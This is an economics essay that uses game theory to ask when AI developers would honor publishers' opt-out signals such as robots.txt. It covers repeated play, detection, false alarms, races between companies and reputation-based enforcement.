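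T could fall from 16 to 9 if the data adds little to the model and customers think badly of a developer that is the only one to ignore opt-outs. With the other payoffs unchanged, a developer now gets 10 from honoring and 9 from defecting if its rival honors. If its rival defects, it still gets 6 from defecting and 3 from honoring. Mutual honoring is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player wants to cooperate if it can be sure that the other will.

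Trust is enough to sustain honoring in this game, but developers need a fair amount of it. Let p be the probability that the rival honors. The expected payoff is 10p + 3(1 − p) from honoring and 9p + 6(1 − p) from defecting, so honoring is better only when p is above 0.75. If T were 5 instead of 9, p would only need to be above 0.375.

The reason T has dropped also matters. Bad publicity may affect only a developer that defects alone, in which case P stays at 6. A court would penalize every defector. With a penalty of 7, T would drop from 16 to 9 and P from 6 to −1. Honoring would then give a developer the higher payoff whether the other honors (10 against 9) or defects (3 against −1), so neither would need to trust the other.

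Finally, suppose T is back at 16 and P rises from 6 to 13. Each developer still does better by defecting, but both now prefer mutual defection, which gives each of them 13, to mutual honoring, which gives each of them 10. A developer can't deter its rival by threatening to ignore opt-outs as well, because the rival would prefer that outcome to mutual honoring. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a developer that always defects gets at least 13 in every period whatever its rival does, so no threat from its rival can hold it to an agreement that gives it 10.

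### Who is harmed when everyone defects

Defection first harms publishers, who don't appear in the table. They lose control of their work, possible license fees and some of their readers. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which Google's AI Overviews drew visitors away from the sites they summarized. If nothing else happens, developers as a group have better products and pay nothing for the content. This is the game with P = 13, in which developers face no dilemma among themselves, though the outcome may be very unfair to publishers.

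The extra data might instead only shift customers from one developer to the other. Then the gains cancel out when both defect, and each ends up near 10. P falls clearly below 10 only if mutual defection also harms developers. Publishers might block them or stop producing content they need, courts might award damages, or legislators might pass stricter rules. In the example, if mutual defection would otherwise give each developer 13, these harms have to reduce that payoff by more than 3 to create a dilemma.

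When a publisher adds a refusal to robots.txt, only the developers that honor it lose the page. New opt-outs therefore lower R and S but leave defectors as well off as before, which increases the temptation to defect. A paywall, or a server that refuses AI crawlers, makes defectors worse off too. The rapid growth of robots.txt refusals since 2023 is thus evidence that publishers object, but not that defectors are worse off.

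Ignoring signals also harms developers more slowly, through lost content. Dai and colleagues argue that creators who go unpaid will produce less and worse work. In their mathematical model, people's writing also becomes more alike as they rely on AI to produce it, and training on that writing makes later models worse. This harms every developer, including those that honored opt-outs, so a single developer protects little of its own future supply by honoring them.

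Large publishers can probably threaten to withhold content more credibly than small ones. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that trains an AI on its creators' work and shares the AI revenue with them. Creators who supply much of the content have the strongest reason to withhold it, because their work would strengthen an AI that competes for their audience. A minor creator is often better off sharing for the payment, and its sharing makes withholding less worthwhile for the others. The model covers creators on one platform, but the same pressure could weaken a joint refusal by publishers across the web.

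### When a standard needs enforcement

A common format for opt-outs doesn't by itself change these payoffs. Gahnberg (2024), in *AI-Control*, a paper for that year's workshop on opt-outs, explains why by distinguishing coordination from collaboration. The Internet Protocol, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, solves a coordination problem. Everyone wants to use the same rules as everyone else, and a company that departs from them mainly cuts itself off, so such a standard needs little policing.

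A collaboration problem remains after everyone has agreed on the rules, because at least one party gains by breaking them. Gahnberg gives the Fairtrade label as an example of a solution. Producers who meet its conditions can charge more, but only if someone checks that they comply, since otherwise shoppers couldn't tell them from producers who cheat.

Opt-outs involve both problems. Publishers and developers need to agree on a format that crawlers can read, which is mostly a coordination problem. Getting developers to obey is a collaboration problem. Gahnberg describes defection as a cost-benefit calculation in which a developer is likely to ignore an opt-out if the content is valuable enough or if nobody would notice. The two problems also affect each other, because a developer can use an ambiguous signal as an excuse for ignoring it. A clear format such as the shared training token removes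 that excuse but doesn't make the content any less valuable to the developer.

How much enforcement is needed depends on the payoffs. With T = 9, public promises to support the token could be enough if each company believes the others. With T = 16, someone has to detect defection and penalize it, and rivals could do part of this by withdrawing their own cooperation. With P = 13, rivals would gain if the arrangement collapsed, so the penalties have to come from publishers, customers or the state.

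### Which developers face which game

The Apertus team set out to build a model that complies with European rules, and it would presumably honor opt-outs even if every company ignored them. Its success shows that a developer can honor opt-outs and still build a useful model, but it doesn't show that a company under commercial pressure would choose to.

It is reasonable to guess that a large company training a general-purpose model on old web text is in an assurance game. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the data covered by signals adds little, and such a company can license the parts it wants most. The guess could be wrong for the largest models, because even a small improvement may win customers and nobody outside the companies has measured how much the data improves these models.

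A developer of a specialized model is more likely to face the prisoner's dilemma. Among the 50 sites whose refusals removed the most pages from FineWeb-Edu, the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion. A company that sells a medical assistant has more to gain from the medical pages than a company whose chatbot mostly helps with email, and it loses more if a competitor uses them first.

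Developers are also strongly tempted to ignore signals with user-triggered fetchers, because users notice immediately when a chatbot can't open a page. Whether this creates a dilemma for developers depends on how publishers respond. If publishers keep serving the pages, all the chatbots give better answers and the publishers bear the loss, which resembles the game with P = 13. If enough publishers block the fetchers on their servers, P drops and developers have a common interest in honoring the signals. For now, Anthropic gets S, because it promises that its fetcher will obey robots.txt, while OpenAI and Perplexity make no such promise for theirs.

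An obscure scraping company has the least reason to honor signals. Few customers know its name, and if publishers respond by blocking AI crawlers in general, larger companies bear most of the harm. For such a company, P may well exceed R even when the leading developers would all prefer mutual honoring. Its defection can prevent mutual honoring among developers who are otherwise in an assurance game. If a developer with T = 9 faces a rival that will defect regardless, it does better by defecting too, which gets it 6 instead of 3, unless the rival is too small to take its customers.

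## When does repeated play make honoring pay?

Developers train new models and crawl the web year after year, so a developer that ignores opt-outs now may soon face rivals that ignore them too. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 16, R = 10, P = 6 and S = 3, that prospect can make honoring opt-outs the better choice. Whether it does depends mainly on how much developers care about the future and how quickly they notice that a rival has defected.

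### The basic threshold

A developer's discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 now if it arrives next period and 8.1 if it arrives in two periods.

Suppose each of two developers honors opt-outs until it sees the other defect, and then ignores them forever. This strategy is called grim trigger, the unforgiving version of a trigger strategy. Suppose also that each developer learns of a defection before the next period begins.

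A developer that always honors earns R in every period, which adds up to R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). A developer that defects earns T once and P in every period after that, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Honoring pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the example's payoffs, the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. A developer with a δ of 0.9 gets 100 from honoring and 70 from defecting. With a δ of 0.5, it gets 20 from honoring and 22 from defecting, so it defects.

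A company can easily meet a threshold of 0.6 if δ depends only on its borrowing rate. At 10 percent a year, δ is about 0.91, and the rate would have to reach 67 percent to bring δ down to 0.6. The chance that the game ends also lowers δ. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI. Each round is followed by another with probability 0.8, which serves as the discount factor. The same formula gives a threshold of 0.35 for that experiment's payoffs.

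Economists know this calculation best from the study of price-fixing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, uses it to show when rival firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The Commission wanted to prevent that kind of cooperation, but the market conditions that make it easier would also help developers who want to keep honoring opt-outs.

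### Slow or uncertain detection

If a rival needs L periods to discover a defection, the defector earns T in each of them before its payoff drops to P. Honoring then pays if

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

L = 1 gives the basic case. With L = 4, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.6, or about 0.88. The delay's length in calendar time is what matters, so dividing the year into months doesn't change the result. The monthly discount factor is closer to 1, but the defector has more months before anyone responds.

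Delays this long are plausible for training. A site's server log records a crawler's visit to a disallowed page immediately, but training on an archived copy may be discovered only years later, or never. A developer could therefore have good reason to keep its crawler off a page but little reason to keep the page out of its training data.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar effect in a model of two AI companies. Each company can race ahead or pace itself, which means advancing no faster than safety research does. A company can race in secret until it deploys its model, and it keeps the lead it has gained even if its rival then starts racing too. For a middle range of risk, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track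 their internal work.

Their companies have one motive for restraint that developers deciding whether to honor opt-outs lack. Racing ahead of safety exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their profits, and if the risk is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay. A developer that trains on newspaper articles despite the publisher's opt-out may provoke lawsuits or new laws that also hurt its rivals, but that prospect is a much weaker deterrent than losing all future profits.

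Detection may also be a matter of luck. Let q be the chance per period that a defection is discovered and attributed to the right developer. One period of defection gains T − R. With probability q it costs R − P in every later period, and those losses add up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Honoring pays if

δq/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

The right-hand side is 6/4, or 1.5. The threshold for δ is again 0.6 if q is 1, but it rises to about 0.86 if q is 0.25 and about 0.94 if q is 0.1. A developer that plans to keep defecting until someone catches it faces the same threshold, because each further period brings the same gain and the same risk.

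This formula assumes that a defection not detected in the period when it happens will never be detected. But a lawsuit can force a company to disclose old training records, so the real risk may be higher than q.

### The folk theorem

These results are instances of a general one in Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. If players repeat a round indefinitely and are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of the single round does. They keep to that outcome until someone deviates, and then play the single-round equilibrium forever. The threat is credible because no player gains by being the only one to depart from that equilibrium. Mutual honoring is such an outcome because it gives each developer 10, while mutual defection, the single-round equilibrium, gives each 6.

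The folk theorem extends this to every feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the theorem holds even when threats must be credible and players discount future payoffs somewhat. Their proof covers all two-player games, but with more players it needs a technical condition that makes it possible to reward those who carried out a punishment. The extension adds nothing in the developers' game, because a developer can always secure a payoff of 6 by defecting.

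The theorem establishes only that cooperation is possible. Two patient developers could also take turns ignoring opt-outs, for an average payoff of about 9.5 each. They could honor the opt-outs of publishers with good lawyers and ignore the rest. They could keep their training crawlers off disallowed pages while letting their user-triggered fetchers open them, which is close to what OpenAI does now. And they could both defect forever, which is an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory identifies the possible equilibria but does not predict which will emerge.

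Repetition reduces the trust that developers need. Suppose a developer believes that its rival plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. If δ is 0.9, playing grim trigger earns 100 against a trigger player and 57 against a constant defector, while always defecting earns 70 and 60, respectively. The developer risks 3 for a chance to gain 30, so it should start by honoring if p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Public promises and a common format such as the shared training token could plausibly bring p that high, since companies can use them to show which rule they intend to follow.

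The argument also requires that nobody know when the game will end. If both developers know which period is the last, they will defect in it because they have no future cooperation to lose. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the period before it, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin give the repeated prisoner's dilemma as the classic example of this unraveling. Developers who all expected to stop needing web text after a certain year would have the same problem.

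### False alarms

A grim trigger, which answers a single violation with permanent retaliation, is dangerous when evidence of violations is unreliable. Kim and colleagues found that some apparent violations by otherwise respectful bots came from other programs using those bots' names. One such incident could end cooperation under a grim trigger even though nobody had defected.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how rivals can sustain cooperation when they can't directly observe cheating. In its model, firms keep prices high by limiting production. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that someone is cheating or only that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a set trigger, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then limit production again.

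A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. If the trigger price and the length of the war are right, no firm overproduces. Price wars still happen because demand is sometimes weak, and every firm knows this is the reason. Green and Porter explain that firms can't ignore a low price even when nobody has cheated, because if low prices had no consequences, each firm would gain by overproducing and the restraint would end.

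In one of their numerical examples, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railroad freight in the 1880s, an industry they think fits the model well.

The same reasoning applies to the developers' game. Let f be the chance of a false alarm in a period when everyone honors, and let q now be the chance of an alarm when someone has defected. With permanent punishment, honoring pays if

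δ(q − f)/(1 − δ + δf) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

False alarms weaken the incentive to honor signals in two ways. A developer that honors them may be punished anyway, so defecting raises the risk of punishment only by q − f. Cooperation is also worth less, because it will eventually break down whatever the developer does.

With δ = 0.9, q = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the left-hand side is about 2.8, well above the required 1.5, so permanent punishment deters defection. But the first false alarm ends cooperation for good, which cuts the average discounted payoff from 10 to about 8.8. Shorter punishments raise this average. The shortest that still deters defection lasts six periods and brings the average to about 9.3. Cooperation then lasts 20 periods on average between breakdowns.

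If q is 0.25, the left-hand side drops to about 1.2 and no punishment is long enough to sustain honoring. Without false alarms, a δ of 0.9 would have exceeded the threshold of 0.86 for that q. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is enough to eliminate that equilibrium, so better evidence may do more for honoring than harsher retaliation.

Green and Porter's result also implies that if several developers stopped honoring opt-outs after a disputed accusation, they might be in a punishment phase that makes later honoring possible. Observers would probably conclude that the arrangement had failed. They could tell the difference by whether the developers had a shared understanding of when to resume, which nothing in the developers' current promises provides.

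### When developers see different evidence

The firms in Green and Porter's model all watch the same price, so they agree on when a price war starts and ends. Developers have no such common signal, because each publisher sees its own server log, each developer knows its own training data, and a rumor may reach one company and not another.

Suppose developer A finds evidence that developer B has defected, and A responds by ignoring opt-outs too. Developer C has not seen the evidence, so it concludes that A defected first and retaliates against A. If A foresees this, it may prefer to keep quiet about B and continue honoring opt-outs. But then the threat of retaliation does less to deter B from defecting.

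Game theorists call this situation private monitoring. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) traces its difficulty to the players' lack of common information. *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris) studies how even small differences in what players see can make coordination fail.

Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that a version of Friedman's result holds again if players can make public statements and their private signals are informative enough. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies earlier work of this kind to companies that have agreed to share information about security problems but are each tempted to withhold their own. The companies can sustain sharing with a common public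 assessment of who complies, or with private assessments that they report to each other.

AI developers would have trouble relying on each other's statements, since a company can gain by falsely accusing a competitor or denying its own violations. A finding published by someone with no stake in the competition could give them a shared signal, as the market price does for Green and Porter's firms. The finding would not have to be perfectly accurate, as long as every developer saw the same one and knew that the others had seen it.

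### Races and short horizons

Judging by interest rates, developers seem patient, but a race could make them much less so. Suppose that in each period there is a chance h that one company gets so far ahead that the others' conduct no longer affects anyone's payoff. Next period's cooperation then matters only with probability 1 − h, so the effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − h). If h is 0.2, a δ of 0.9 becomes 0.72. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same correction for markets in which a drastic innovation may wipe out the existing firms.

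How much of this risk honoring can withstand depends on detection:

| How rivals discover a defection | Discount factor needed | Highest h that a δ of 0.9 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the next period | 0.60 | 33% |
| With a 25% chance each period | 0.86 | 5% |
| After four periods | 0.88 | 2% |
| With a 10% chance each period | 0.94 | none |

An effective discount factor of 0.72 is thus enough only when rivals notice a defection almost immediately. Slower detection also increases the trust needed at the start. The developer in the earlier example must now believe there is at least a 41 percent chance that its rival will reciprocate, up from 9 percent.

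Nobody knows the value of h, so a developer acts on what its leaders believe it to be. If they expect one company to pull decisively ahead within a few years, they have reason to take what content they can now, even if they turn out to be wrong.

So far the race has ended at random, regardless of what the developers did. If defecting also helps a developer win, the temptation to defect is greater. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100 and a period of training on refused text raises the chance of winning by five percentage points. That adds 5 to T, bringing it to 21, and raises the threshold under immediate detection from 0.6 to 0.73. The effective discount factor of 0.72 is then below the threshold even with immediate detection.

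The pressure to ignore content-use signals is probably greatest on developers that are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* describes a game in which players choose between a safe action that moves them one step ahead and an unsafe one that moves them one and a half. The final prize is 100, and each round has a prize of 4. Falling behind drove players toward the unsafe action. The experiment concerns safety rather than data, but a trailing developer might see using text against its owner's wishes as a similar shortcut.

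Market growth has the opposite effect. Ivaldi and colleagues show that in a market growing at a steady rate, future payoffs count for more because they are larger. Growth of 25 percent per period would raise an effective discount factor of 0.72 back to 0.9. The AI market is growing fast, so developers have much future business to protect. But growth also attracts new companies, and an entrant that ignores opt-outs can end the arrangement even if the existing developers all honor them. A developer that expects the arrangement to end this way has less to lose by defecting first.

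The temptation also varies over time. Ivaldi and colleagues find that cooperation on prices is hardest to maintain when demand is at its peak, because cheating then brings the largest gain and the later punishment is no harsher than usual. A developer may face a similar temptation when preparing an important new model. If T is 22 in such a period and 16 in ordinary ones, honoring in the tempting period requires a δ of at least 0.75. A developer could therefore honor opt-outs for years and then ignore them for the model where they matter most.

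### Data that a defector keeps

In the basic formula, the defector's payoff drops to P as soon as its rival retaliates. That fits a price cut, which stops bringing in customers once competitors match it. Text is different because a developer that has copied an archive keeps the copy during the punishment.

If the copied data keeps the defector's payoff at 8 during the punishment instead of 6, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 6/8, or 0.75. If the data keeps the payoff at 10 or more, retaliation leaves the defector no worse off than mutual honoring would, and no discount factor is high enough to sustain honoring.

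Ivaldi and colleagues discuss a close parallel in industries such as paper, where a company can break a tacit understanding by building a new mill. The mill lasts for decades, so rivals face a "fait accompli" and may have to adapt. They cite work by Kühn showing that firms cannot sustain any tacit understanding to limit capacity if demand is constant and capacity never wears out. When demand grows or capacity wears out quickly, firms have to keep building, and rivals get new chances to retaliate.

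News goes out of date quickly, so developers have to keep returning for new articles, and rivals and publishers can respond each time. A medical textbook or a novel stays useful for much longer, so developers have less reason to return. Repeated play should therefore protect new material better than archives. It helps least when a publisher's entire value lies in an archive that developers have not yet copied.

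### More than two developers

Cooperation becomes harder with more rivals, because each firm has a smaller share of the cooperative profit to protect and more customers to win from others. In Ivaldi and colleagues' basic example, n identical firms share a market at a high price, and a firm that undercuts the others takes all the customers for one period. The required discount factor is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

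The numbers exaggerate the effect for AI, since no developer would win every customer by training on newspapers that refused permission. But the direction is probably the same. One defector among ten developers can attract customers from the other nine. Those nine may also hesitate to give up a useful arrangement because of one small company.

Noise makes cooperation in large groups even harder to sustain. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring (2014)* covers games with many players in which one player's action barely changes what the others observe. In every period of any equilibrium, the players act approximately as they would in an equilibrium of the one-round game, so in a prisoner's dilemma cooperation largely disappears. Developers would face this problem if they watched only an industry-wide total of visits to disallowed pages, because one company's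 visits would barely change the total. Logs that identify each company's crawler avoid the problem, but only for companies whose crawlers give their real names.

Mutual retaliation is most plausible among a few leading developers that watch one another closely. But an obscure scraping company can sell its data to any of them without taking part in the arrangement.

### Would rivals carry out the punishment?

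In the developers' game, the threat to retaliate looks credible because once a rival has started to defect, a developer earns 6 by defecting too and 3 by continuing to honor the signals.

However, this punishment can't be confined to the defector. When a developer retaliates by ignoring opt-outs, it takes content from publishers who did nothing wrong. The defector suffers only indirectly, by losing its advantage over the retaliating developer and sharing in any blocking and lawsuits that follow. Developers that still honor opt-outs suffer from the blocking too. In Green and Porter's model, a price war can't target a single cheater either, because all the firms sell at one market price.

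Developers may also be too willing to retaliate. If ignoring opt-outs is profitable in itself, as in the version of the game where P is 13, a rival's defection gives a developer a welcome excuse to ignore them too. A developer might exaggerate weak evidence against a competitor to create that excuse. For publishers, this is the worst feature of relying on trigger strategies, because cooperation collapses in the cases where their content is most valuable.

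Where P is 6, by contrast, both developers have good reason to renegotiate after a defection, because they would earn 10 each by forgiving it and only 6 each by ignoring opt-outs. But a developer that expects forgiveness will defect, collect 16 and then offer to return to honoring them. Green and Porter's answer to the question of forgiveness explains why firms would want a strict rule in advance, but they could still renegotiate that rule after a defection.

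One remedy is a punishment that the injured developer doesn't want to cancel. Suppose the defector must honor opt-outs for one period while its rival ignores them, and then both honor them again. The defector gets 3 in that period instead of 10, a loss that outweighs its earlier gain of 6 if δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. Its rival gets 16, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The defector accepts the penalty if refusing would only delay it by a period.

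This solves the developers' problem but harms publishers, because a second company now uses the content that the first one took. Monetary compensation could keep the incentive without harming publishers. If the defector had to pay, whoever was owed the money would want to collect it, and nobody would have to ignore another opt-out.

Retaliation also hurts some companies less than others. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with lower costs has less to fear from a price war and is harder to discipline. A large developer with its own search index, video site or social network depends less on other people's pages, and small competitors can do little to hurt it by ignoring opt-outs themselves. If such a company still earned 8 when everyone defected, its threshold would be 0.75, compared with 0.6 for everyone else.

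### Contact in several markets

Large AI companies deal with one another in many areas besides training data. They may share warnings about security threats, agree on technical standards or buy computing power from each other. If a company breaks its word on opt-outs, the others could stop cooperating with it in these areas too, which would punish the company without harming publishers.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, identified conditions under which contact across several markets helps firms cooperate. The markets must differ in some way. If two developers play two opt-out games in parallel with the same payoffs, a developer that defects will do so in both at once, since it will be punished in both. All the payoffs then double, and the threshold stays at 0.6.

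Suppose the second game is the exchange of security warnings, with T = 12, R = 10 and P = 4. A developer gains little by cheating and loses a lot if the exchange ends, so cooperation needs a δ of only 0.25. If the developers treat a violation in either game as a violation in both, the combined payoffs are T = 28, R = 20 and P = 10, and the threshold is 8/18, or about 0.44. Two developers with a δ of 0.5 would ignore opt-outs if the games were separate, but would honor them if the games were linked.

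Ivaldi and colleagues give a similar example with prices. Two firms share one market and compete with a third firm in another. Taken separately, keeping prices high requires a discount factor of 0.5 in the first market and 0.67 in the second. The two firms can keep prices high in both markets with a discount factor of 0.6 by giving the third firm a larger share of the second market and relying on their contact in the first.

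Linking is risky when evidence is unreliable, because a forged crawler name could interrupt the exchange of security warnings as well as the honoring of opt-outs. Companies might reasonably refuse to put the exchange at risk over a disputed server log. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring (2016)* studies this problem for players who see only their own noisy signals in each market. It looks for strategies that work without any player having to guess what the other has seen.

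Linking also works only on companies that have something else to lose. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic probably do, since they depend on common standards and on one another's goodwill in several areas. A company that only sells scraped copies of web pages has no second market in which others could punish it.

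## When does reputation keep a developer honest?

Other groups besides rival developers could punish a developer for ignoring opt-outs. Publishers could refuse to serve its crawlers, licensors could raise their prices, and customers, employees or investors could leave. Economists have described three ways the fear of such losses can keep a company honest. Each requires different conditions, and publishers so far meet few of them.

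### Imitating a company that never cheats

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies a chain store with a monopoly in several towns. In one town after another, a competitor decides whether to open a shop, and the chain decides whether to respond with a price war. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the town, so the chain would start one only to deter later competitors. In the last town no later competitors remain, so the chain shares. The last competitor expects this, so a price war in the second-to-last town would deter no one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Cooperation fails for the same reason in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end.

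A little doubt about the chain's motives changes the result. Suppose competitors think the chain might be an aggressive type that profits from price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even one town would reveal that it is ordinary. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a competitor gains half a unit by entering peacefully and loses half a unit in a price war. If competitors initially see a 10 percent chance that the chain is aggressive, they stay out of every town except the last three. By the same formula, a 0.1 percent chance would keep them out of all but the last nine.

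*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar result in a model where competitors think the firm may be following a fixed rule. It also shows that a firm will give up more for a reputation if it expects to use that reputation more often and cares more about later periods.

For opt-outs, the truly aggressive chain corresponds to a developer that honors them whatever the consequences, as the Apertus team probably would. A company that cares only about profit might also honor them if publishers responded by giving it search-crawler access or licenses that they would refuse a known cheat. This works only if publishers are unsure of the company's motives, can see how it has treated others, and will deal with it many more times. A developer that wants one archive and never expects to return has little reason to build a reputation.

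Publishers rarely see what a developer trains on, so a company that cared only about its reputation would keep its crawler off disallowed pages and get copies of them elsewhere.

### Why noisy evidence wears a reputation away

The chain store's competitors see every earlier price war. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) instead studied cases where people see conduct only through noisy evidence, in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. They proved that a player who imitates a committed type eventually loses its reputation, as long as the evidence is good enough to tell the two apart over time.

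Once publishers are nearly certain that a developer is principled, they will attribute a single bad report to error, so the developer can cheat occasionally and lose almost nothing. But repeated cheating produces more bad reports than error alone would, so publishers gradually learn that the developer isn't principled.

Suppose a principled developer attracts a bad report in 5 percent of periods, and a developer that always cheats attracts one in 25 percent. If publishers are 99 percent sure that a developer is principled, one bad report lowers their confidence only to about 95 percent. Even if the developer cheated constantly, their confidence would take roughly 20 periods to fall to 50 percent.

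If a period is a year, that is longer than large language models have existed. The theorem concerns the very long run, and a reputation can restrain a company for years before it wears out. The theorem also assumes a company's character never changes. If publishers think new managers might be more or less principled than the old ones, they always have something left to learn, and a reputation can recover.

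### Profits that a cheat would lose

Reputation can also matter when everyone knows a company cares only about money. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) consider firms that promise high quality but can secretly supply something cheaper to make. Customers discover the quality after buying and tell one another, so a firm that cheats once loses all its future high-quality sales.

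Surprisingly, even this perfect communication isn't enough. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, an honest firm earns no profit that it would mind losing, so it cheats. The firm keeps its promise only if customers pay enough above cost to make its future profits worth more than the gain from cheating. With an interest rate of r, the condition is

profit from cheating once / yearly profit from honesty < (1 + r)/r

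At 10 percent, the right-hand side is 11. If honoring opt-outs earned a developer an extra $5 million a year, say from corporate customers who insist on it, the developer would forgo a one-time profit of up to $55 million from ignoring them. If competing models became so similar that they sold at cost, this restraint would disappear.

The threat of losing customers is also weaker if a firm can then recover its investments, for instance by selling its machines. Money spent on building a brand is hard to recover, which is why Klein and Leffler treat heavy advertising as a sign that a firm will keep its promises. Customers must also know which firm cheated for the threat to work. Otherwise the whole industry loses sales, much as publishers who can't identify a scraper may block AI crawlers in general.

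This model fits opt-outs imperfectly because the people the firm cheats are its own customers. When a developer trains on pages whose publishers have opted out, the publishers suffer, while the chatbot's users may get better answers. The argument works best for publishers who sell licenses, since they can stop dealing with a developer that wrongs them, and is much weaker for ordinary users.

### Punishment by a whole community

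A small publisher can barely hurt a developer by refusing to deal with it, but thousands of publishers acting together could. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a community whose members keep changing partners can sustain cooperation if members punish those who cheated someone else. It also shows that the community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a license, that the community updates systematically.

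*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) gives a simple rule for such a community. Traders deal honestly by default. If a trader cheats, the next partner is entitled to cheat that trader in return, and the offender has to deal honestly in that round, after which the punishment ends. The partner is willing to punish because cheating the offender is profitable and because a trader who fails to punish becomes a target too.

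To state how patient the traders must be, set the payoff from mutual honesty at 1 and from mutual cheating at 0. Let α be the payoff from cheating an honest partner and −β the payoff from being honest with a cheat. The rule is an equilibrium if

δ ≥ the larger of β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β)

On this scale, the payoffs of 16, 10, 6 and 3 from the developers' game give α = 2.5 and β = 0.75, so the threshold is about 0.86. This is the same as the threshold for the one-period penalty between two developers, because the offender is penalized in the same way.

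Reputation works only if traders know who has cheated. In a large community, telling everyone about every deal would be impractical. Milgrom and colleagues argue that the private judges of medieval Europe, who administered a merchants' code called the Law Merchant, solved this problem. In their model, a trader can take a dispute to the judge only if they asked about the partner's record before the deal. Traders therefore check records to protect themselves, and so learn whom to boycott. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025) compares the arrangement to a central ledger and stresses how little information each trader needs.

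Milgrom and colleagues drew much of the inspiration for their model from the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries, but the history is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, rather than private bodies, enforced contracts there. If they are right, the fairs aren't an example of private records alone keeping traders honest, though the model's logic doesn't depend on the fairs.

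Kandori also gave an example in which a community cooperates even though each member knows only their own experience. But in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) show that cooperation without communication is impossible if there is a small chance that any given player never cooperates. Letting partners talk to each other restores it. Some crawlers will probably always ignore robots.txt, so publishers need to share records that name the offender.

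Online marketplaces keep such records, and *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes two problems with them. On eBay, buyers hesitated to rate bad sellers because the sellers could rate them badly in return, and in 2008 the company stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings. A cheat can also come back under a new name. One remedy is to give every newcomer worse terms until it has earned trust, so that a new name has little value. Crawlers can change names easily, and a publisher that refuses every crawler it doesn't know applies roughly this remedy.

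### Whom publishers let in

Some news publishers have begun to disallow all bots except those they approve. Dow Jones has disallowed all bots by default since May 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026), and the *Journal*'s robots.txt lists exceptions for more than 60. Reuters and Time have also adopted lists of approved bots. The practice is still rare. Known Agents found that about 2 percent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallow every bot by default. Most of these publishers only ask bots to stay away, but People Inc. blocks them on its servers. When it began doing so by default, the number of bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

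These lists could serve as the labels in Kandori's model, but publishers don't seem to base them on whether a developer honors opt-outs. The *Journal* admits three OpenAI bots, and OpenAI has a license from its parent company, News Corp. *The Atlantic* admits only bots whose developers have a license or that bring it many readers. A Dow Jones executive told Deck that the new policy signals to outsiders that they must negotiate for access. A developer that honored every opt-out would gain nothing from such a list unless it also bought a license or sent many readers, while one that paid could stay on the list even if it ignored other publishers' opt-outs.

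Publishers also have little incentive to punish a developer for ignoring another publisher's signals. Punishing an offender is profitable in Milgrom and colleagues' model, but a publisher that blocks a developer may lose readers, while all publishers share the benefit of better behavior. There is also no penalty for a publisher that keeps serving a known offender.

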